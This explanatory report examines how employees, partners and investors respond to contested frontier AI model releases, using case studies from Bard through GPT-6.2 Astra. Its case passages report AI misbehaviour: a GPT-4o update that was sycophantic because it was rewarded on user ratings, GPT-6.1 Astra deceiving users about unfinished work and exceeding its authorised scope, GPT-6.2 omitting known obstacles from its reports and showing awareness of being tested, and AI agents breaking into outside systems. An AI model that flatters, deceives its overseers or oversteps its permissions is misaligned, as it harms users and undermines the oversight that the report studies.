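# How employees, partners and investors respond to contested AI model releases

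## Who decides to release a model, and who else can react?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of their releases are contested, meaning that people inside or close to the company believe it should delay, limit or cancel them. Those people can object internally, keep quiet, praise the release, sign a letter, take their concern to an outsider or leave. Firms that rent computers to the lab, build on its models or own its shares have similar choices.

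Several well-known disputes at frontier labs since 2023 concern how a company trains its models, how fast the field is moving or how the company handles information, rather than a particular release. A release differs from these because it has a procedure, with documents, an advisory committee and someone who makes the decision, whereas a person who objects to the pace of AI in general has no specific decision-maker to take the objection to.

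### From finished model to launch

A lab sets out its procedure for release decisions in its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, shows that the elements these frameworks share include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some oversight of whether the company follows its own rules. The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

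OpenAI tracks three kinds of model ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It wants to prevent severe harm, by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

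Staff run automated tests on every covered model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. They treat a score as the least the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get past the safeguards. The company also compiles a Safeguards Report on the protections a launch needs. It covers each way harm could happen, the safeguard against it, how well that safeguard works and how much risk is left.

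Most testing still happens in-house, Kumari observed in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders have been involved for some time. OpenAI reports in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, with access to successive versions for several months before deployment. But the company commits to outside evaluation only for launches where it judges this warranted and feasible. It promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

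In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four outside evaluators that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data and model versions saved partway through training, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

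*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms for its work at OpenAI. Six people work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. The quoted terms do not give Apollo a vote on a launch.

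The two internal reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk.

A company can decide to release a model without releasing it to everyone at once. In June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, on the Trump administration's recommendation. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". So a government can become part of the release process even though OpenAI's framework gives it no role in the final decision.

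The company publishes a system card at launch, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked ability and its reasoning for the release, with redactions where it considers them necessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also requires it to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that judgement might no longer hold.

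Outsiders usually read the case for a release after the decision is made. Employees can see more, and perhaps sooner, because any of them may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

Release decisions have also started to come earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Under this scheme, the first contested step may well be letting the company's own staff use a model for practical work, months before any customer sees it.

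### Who can say no

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. Leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The Safety and Security Committee reviews leadership's decisions on behalf of the board, which sits above the chief executive and can reverse them.

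That text dates from April 2025 and is becoming outdated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. The November post still mentions both bodies, but in looser terms: determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups. If that is right, it changes who tests the models more than who decides to release them.

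OpenAI's control over its own rules matters most at the top threshold, where it wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result. The 2025 text required that, if a model had Critical cyber ability, OpenAI halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first placed a model at that level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, which also set out the safeguards the company considered necessary.

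Competitors' releases can also affect the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that experts split over a change under which OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower, allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it stays more protective than the competitor. Even so, an employee who objects to a launch may be told that another company has already launched.

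Anthropic's arrangement gives a larger role to a body outside management. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the 2025 versions, that officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy around published Risk Reports. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of the company's directors, to request outside review of those reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. None of the changes Anthropic lists up to version 3.3, of May 2026, adds a power to stop a launch. The company also made explicit that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, though this does not oblige it to pause.

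Google DeepMind first published its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Under the revised text, a model that has reached one of the danger thresholds can be generally released only after a corporate governance body finds its written safety case adequate. On paper, this is a stricter requirement than OpenAI's, but Google still makes the decision itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed going further by having labs submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

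### The case for releasing in steps

A release that people doubt may still be the right decision. OpenAI (2025) lists iterative deployment among the foundations of its framework, meaning that it releases systems in steps and improves safeguards as problems appear in use. Altman gave the fuller argument in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a model, so a lab learns fastest from real use, and its mistakes do less harm while the models are still fairly weak. Gradual release also gives the public, legislators and other institutions time to adjust. A lab that worked in secret for years and then released a far stronger model would have only one chance to get it right.

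Supporters can add that holding a model back has drawbacks too, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who repair them. They can also argue for release from the limits of testing, which doubters often cite as a reason to wait. Kumari describes an Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. To a supporter of iterative deployment, that is a reason to study real conversations with a small group of users and the means to withdraw access.

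The argument for staged release depends on small problems appearing before large ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote to its framework, where it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but accepts that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Much of the disagreement over a particular model is about which kind of risk it poses. A staged release is a sensible way to find problems if misuse would begin with minor, visible incidents, but not if the first serious incident could be the catastrophe.

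### Who else has a stake

Safety staff usually know the most about a model's dangers, and they know which tests the company cut short or never ran. They risk their standing with colleagues and their place in the next review if they object, but may share the blame for an accident if they don't. Product staff know the launch date, the promises to customers and what a delay would cost, but may know little about the dangerous-capability tests unless they ask for the summary.

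Outside evaluators see only what their contract allows. Their reputation depends on independence, but a harsh report could strain the access they need for their work. Early customers know how the model performs on their own tasks, but they are often bound by a confidentiality agreement and could lose a head start over competitors. Cloud hosts, which supply the lab's computing power and often resell its models, know how much capacity a launch will need but may not know anything about the safety evidence. Some are also investors, as Microsoft is in OpenAI and Amazon is in Anthropic, so a quarrel with the lab could cost them a large customer and reduce the value of their investment. Other investors typically see revenue figures and plans, with more detail if they have a board seat, and can be hurt by either a cancelled launch or a disastrous one.

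Employees are also investors, in a sense. Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares, or rights to shares, that "vest" (are earned) over several years. Someone who leaves early normally gives up whatever has not yet vested, and while the company is private, they can't sell the rest on a stock exchange.

A tender offer is the usual way for employees to sell shares that are otherwise hard to sell. The company arranges for investors to buy the shares at a fixed price during a fixed period, and it normally decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. In a hypothetical case, an employee receives 4,800 shares that vest at 100 a month over four years. After two years she owns 2,400. Investors offer $50 a share and the company lets her sell half of what she owns, so she receives $60,000 before tax. She still holds 1,200 shares that she cannot easily sell, and she would forfeit another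 2,400 by resigning that day. If a successful launch would raise the price at the next offer, she has a financial reason to want the launch and to stay until the sale. She also has a financial reason to be cautious, because an accident that ruined the company would wipe out the same shares, but the accident may never happen, while the sale has a set date.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when they belong to or buy from a firm, party or state that gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change things by objecting (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how the two affect each other.

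Hirschman's most awkward finding for believers in competition was that easy exit can weaken voice. He had watched Nigeria's state railway lose freight to lorries without improving. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained loudest, but they were the first to switch. The state covered the railway's losses, so it could manage without their business, and they were no longer there to complain. People who can leave easily also have less reason to learn how to complain well.

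Hirschman also saw a limit to this effect. Managers can ignore someone who has no way to leave, so a credible threat of exit gives voice some of its force. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave, matters because it keeps critics inside long enough to try voice first. He also noted that leaving does not always get a person away from the harm, as it does for a customer who stops using a bad railway. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it.

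Parts of this theory fit frontier labs well. A respected safety researcher can usually find work at a competitor, so the theory predicts that a lab will tend to lose its best-informed critics first. A researcher who quits over a dangerous model also remains exposed to it, just as an official who resigns over a war remains exposed to the war. Share-based pay fits the theory less well. It slows departures as loyalty does, but a person who stays for unvested shares may feel no attachment to the lab, and she has a financial stake in a launch she might otherwise question.

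Hirschman's scheme needs two additions for contested releases. The first is silence, when an employee doubts the release but stays and raises no objection. From outside, this looks the same as agreement. The second is endorsement, when an employee, partner or investor publicly supports a release. An endorser who has doubts about the model may still be sincere, since someone who accepts the case for iterative deployment can think that releasing the model to a few users is the best way to settle those doubts.

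## What happens when staff object before a launch?

Employees' objections can have the most effect before a launch, when the company can still change its decision. In March 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard over staff objections. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after employees complained about rushed tests, and in April 2025 it launched an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but there is much less evidence that employees argued with their managers in those two cases.

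### Bard, March 2023

Shortly before Google opened Bard to the public, it asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. A third got answers about scuba diving that could have killed someone. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article that Insurance Journal ran in full, draws on screenshots of this discussion and information from 18 current and former workers.

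One employee had already written in an internal message group in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. So the objectors had plenty of examples, but they don't seem to have had data on how often Bard gave dangerous advice or how it compared with other chatbots.

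A more formal objection came from Google's responsible innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. Members submitted a risk evaluation in which they judged Bard unready for release and potentially harmful. According to Bloomberg's sources, the group's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai says the decision was not hers alone. She says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In both accounts, someone senior to the reviewers made the decision.

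In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an anonymous former employee later made the more serious accusation that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before passing them to more senior staff. Gennai replied that the decision was sound because Bard was a preview, and that such reviews were not typical for demonstrations. Google said the claims were old, reflected a single former employee's view and did not accurately describe its launches. The accusation is much weaker evidence than Bloomberg's report, which draws on documents and many more people.

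Google had become more willing to take risks a few months earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in December Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories, and that month Gennai told her group that some scores could be lower. Child safety still needed 100%, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough. Two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary.

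Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees agreed with the launch because they thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

The doubters were right that Bard was inaccurate, since they were describing answers it had already given. Neither article reports that anyone was harmed by following its advice on planes or diving. The two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer and the word "experiment" make it acceptable to release a product that everyone knows is unreliable, and testing Bard could not have settled that question.

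### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI employees objected to how little time was allowed for testing GPT-4o before its launch. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its recently written Preparedness Framework, and its leaders had set a launch date in May. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry.

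Three people described this to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The employees objected that a company that has already planned the party may not be ready to accept that the model has failed. If it would launch whatever the tests found, the tests would be worthless even when their results were correct. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of this was evidence that it was dangerous.

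A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said he had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

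The launch went ahead. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. The preparedness team's representative thought one week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team later agreed not to do it that way again.

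OpenAI accepted much of the complaint about the process but denied that the tests were inadequate. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had resigned that February, before the GPT-4o tests, so he can't speak from experience about that week. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch.

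Nothing in the Post's report suggests that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger. But the staff had predicted only that the process would be bad, and the company later mostly agreed with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out its fifth major update since May 2024 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also encouraged their anger and doubts and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange that Bloomberg found and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines that celebrated hunger.

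OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

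A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked like improvements when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

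The company then put the updated model through its usual checks. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them mainly to track progress over time. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

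The remaining check was an informal "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

According to OpenAI, staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. They had noticed a real problem but had not yet worked out what it was. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone who asked for a delay, and its account doesn't support the idea that staff predicted the failure and were ignored.

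OpenAI saw its choice as whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and has not said who made the decision.

The company watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but was much happier with the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

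#### Why the number won

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the process. The model's good scores therefore gave little indication of its sycophancy.

The A/B test was misleading because people enjoy sycophancy, at least for a while. It counted user reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people was therefore bound to do well.

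Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that 90% of sound updates do well in an A/B test but only 20% of faulty ones do. A good result then cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%, and launching would be reasonable. But if people like the fault, faulty updates also do well 90% of the time, and a good result leaves the chance at 10%.

If the testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. In this example, their vague impression is much better evidence than the precise score. The manager may still trust the score, because anyone can check the method behind it but not the basis for the testers' impression.

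A good counterargument is that testers can be uneasy about almost anything. If they also felt uneasy about half of all sound updates, their unease would raise the chance of a fault only to about 12%, and a company that listened every time would hold back half of its sound updates. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts prove unfounded. Companies rarely publish postmortems on updates that worried testers but turned out fine, so the famous case probably makes testers' impressions look more reliable than they are.

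When a tester has a doubt they can't explain, the best response is often to turn it into a test. A tester who felt that the model was too agreeable could have written a hundred questions in which the user is plainly mistaken, then counted how often the old and new versions went along with the mistake. This takes time, and someone has to guess what the problem is first. A company that wants to benefit from its testers' instincts has to be willing to wait while they work that out.

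OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The company wrote this account itself, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers put their case. But the central point is easy to believe because admitting it went against the company's own interest.

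The doubts proved right more clearly here than in any of the other cases. Supporters of iterative deployment could still take some encouragement from this case, since users exposed within days a problem that the formal tests had missed, and OpenAI was able to undo the change. But OpenAI had expanded the change from a small trial to all users in about two days, so a very large number of people encountered the problem at once.

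### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and to do harder work with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the cancellation on 28 September and that OpenAI then confirmed it to Reuters.

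The tests found two main problems with the new model. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had and had not done. It also sometimes exceeded its authorised scope, meaning the limits of what the user has asked for and allowed. According to Mint, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, likewise reported that the model scored below GPT-6 Astra on both counts.

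Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", Jain said, or in how it told users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. In this case, a model that has learned not to give up may also be less likely to stop at the limits of its permission or to report that it failed.

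Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for anything it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By then OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its AI agents reached outside systems without permission, and it had paused some of its most advanced training. It said GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the latest incident.

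This looks like a model failing a formal test, but it's much less clear that staff dissented. NDTV Profit reported that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, but flagging problems is part of a tester's job. In these reports, no employee, named or anonymous, says they fought the launch or wanted it to go ahead. Nearly all the details come from one newspaper's report and from Jain, who speaks for the company. People inside OpenAI may have argued fiercely, or the results may have been so clear that nobody argued.

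OpenAI was at least able to get clear test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published for the previous model, includes tests of whether that model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. In April 2025 the company had an impression but no test to check it, whereas in September 2026 it had tests for the specific behaviour that worried it. It had also promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The decision is consistent with that promise, though none of the reports links the two.

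The cancellation also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI's list of releases shows that the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the news broke. It advertised Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, with what it described as stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model still had some of its predecessor's problems. System card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has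 a page headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI said it was investigating the causes of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

The doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra can't be fully checked, because the model was never released and nobody knows how it would have behaved in public use. Tests found real misbehaviour, which is a good reason to wait, but they don't show how much harm the delay prevented. The omissions in GPT-6.2 suggest that the problem was hard to fix, and perhaps also that OpenAI was willing to accept some of it. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much GPT-6.2 improved on the model that OpenAI refused to release. thezvi points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

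### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI had held back a model long before this. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version. The company explained in its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing on a large scale.

OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 was its own policy, and no staff revolt is known to have forced it. The loudest objections came from outside researchers who thought OpenAI was being too careful, exaggerating the danger and making the model harder to study. OpenAI's evidence of danger was samples of GPT-2's writing and an argument about how people might misuse the model. It had no record of actual misuse because hardly anyone had the model yet.

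OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers on questions such as how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, which weakened the case for waiting. When OpenAI released its own full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

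The fears about GPT-2 did not come true during the nine-month staged release. This is limited evidence against them, because the delay was meant to make the feared harms less likely. OpenAI presented the staged release partly as practice for more dangerous models, and that practice had some value even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### What decides the outcome?

Whether a launch went ahead might have depended on who had to prove their case, whether the launch date was fixed, and whether the concern matched a written limit.

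| Decision | Who had to prove their case? | Launch date | Test or limit for the worry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Mostly the objectors | No fixed date reported, but a race with ChatGPT | Readiness scores, some of them flexible | Launched as an experiment |
| GPT-4o | Unclear | Fixed for May | Danger thresholds, but no reported minimum time for testing | Launched |
| April 2025 update | The objectors | None reported | No test for sycophancy | Launched, then withdrawn |
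| GPT-6.1 Astra | Those who wanted to launch | Planned for October | Tests for both problems, with an unpublished pass mark | Shelved |
| GPT-2 | Those who wanted a full release | None | None | Released in stages |

The burden of proof fits the outcomes best. Objectors lost when they had to show that a model was unsafe, but companies held the model back when someone had to show that it was safe enough. This explanation becomes circular if we infer from a cancelled launch that its supporters must have had the burden of proof. The April 2025 case is the firmest, since OpenAI itself described how it had framed the question. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the only evidence is Jain's remark about a "bar", made after the decision.

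GPT-4o is a mixed case when it comes to who had the burden of proof. The model had to pass its tests before launch, which formally put the burden on the company. But the team had only one week to test it, and a deadline that short can shift the burden to the people with doubts without changing the rule, because they have to find a problem quickly or not at all.

A launch date seems to affect how well a company tests a model more than whether the company launches it. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts, even though the update had no known deadline and OpenAI thought it too minor to announce in advance. OpenAI had planned a release month for GPT-6.1 Astra but dropped the model on the eve of its developer conference, when disappointing customers would have been awkward. The fallback plan for GPT-4o was therefore sensible, because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without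 committing to that model.

Written limits help employees who object to a launch, because they no longer have to persuade anyone that the worry matters. The clearest example is the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Because OpenAI had written the limit down, it acted without proof that the model was that dangerous. The limit led to a delay and more safeguards, but OpenAI still launched the model less than four weeks later.

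Yet a written limit can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI held back GPT-2 without one. And the three kinds of ability that its Preparedness Framework tracks do not include lying to a user about unfinished work. OpenAI tests for this but has not published the score at which a model fails. It decided that GPT-6.1 Astra's results were bad enough to stop the launch. With GPT-6.2, it measured a decline in how honestly the model reported obstacles, disclosed it and launched anyway. An employee who thought that launch was a mistake could cite the test result but no published rule that the company had broken.

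## Why do many employees who doubt a release keep quiet?

On 24 November 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

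Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. Researchers warned that even internal testing and use carry risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. So the dispute is about both releases and training, and someone who opposes a release may still want training to continue.

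Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios reported no response from executives to the specific charge about profits, though Anthropic's remark about holding back comes close to one.

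This evidence can't show what share of staff agrees, so "many employees" could mean most of the research staff or a small minority. The sources are anonymous, Mills did not choose them at random, and some work outside OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ thousands of people. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, though some may be too frightened to do so.

These people were not completely silent either. They described arguments at work, and some may have argued hard, but they would not criticise their companies publicly under their own names. Keeping a doubt from managers and keeping it from the public have partly different causes.

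Some people at the labs express worry openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September that the speed of development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", echoing an essay by the company's chief executive. Saying this about AI in general is probably easier than saying that a particular model, which named colleagues have approved, should not be released next week.

### Research on silence at work

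Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. The article proposes a theory and reports no survey. A shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, starts with managers, who often dislike criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also assume that employees are out for themselves, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of health. They stop asking for opinions and treat objectors as afraid of change. Employees then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

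Employees can easily overestimate the danger of speaking up. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, someone objects to a decision and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues assume that the objection was the reason, and before long everyone believes that the company punishes critics. OpenAI dismissed some employees in 2026, and their colleagues could draw the same conclusion, whatever the company's reasons were.

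For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs, all of them part-time MBA students at one large university. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

The 85% figure includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, on any subject, and the most common subject was the competence of a colleague or boss. Nine people mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness, which are the subjects closest to a doubt about a launch. The interviewees were few and fairly young, and they were recalling past events. They may also have wanted to seem braver than they were, in which case silence was more common than they admitted. The study is good evidence that silence is common,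 but it doesn't estimate how many people at a frontier lab are hiding doubts.

Some interviewees felt able to raise only certain subjects, usually their own tasks and projects rather than wider problems in the organisation. The equivalent at a lab would be a tester who readily reports that a model failed a test but would not tell her manager that the company should cancel the launch.

### Fear, futility and loyalty

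Twelve of the 40 people interviewed worried that others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or something similar, while nine worried about losing a job or a promotion. A bad reputation can also harm an employee's career without any manager punishing her. Colleagues who think she is difficult may trust her less, leave her out of discussions and stop helping her, and her work then suffers.

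A well-known AI researcher can find another job more easily than most of these interviewees could, so dismissal should frighten her less. But the field is small, and a reputation for being difficult could follow her to the next lab. Labs also pay red-teamers to find faults, so the risk for them probably begins when they say that a fault should delay a launch. The people who told the Washington Post about the rushed tests of GPT-4o asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

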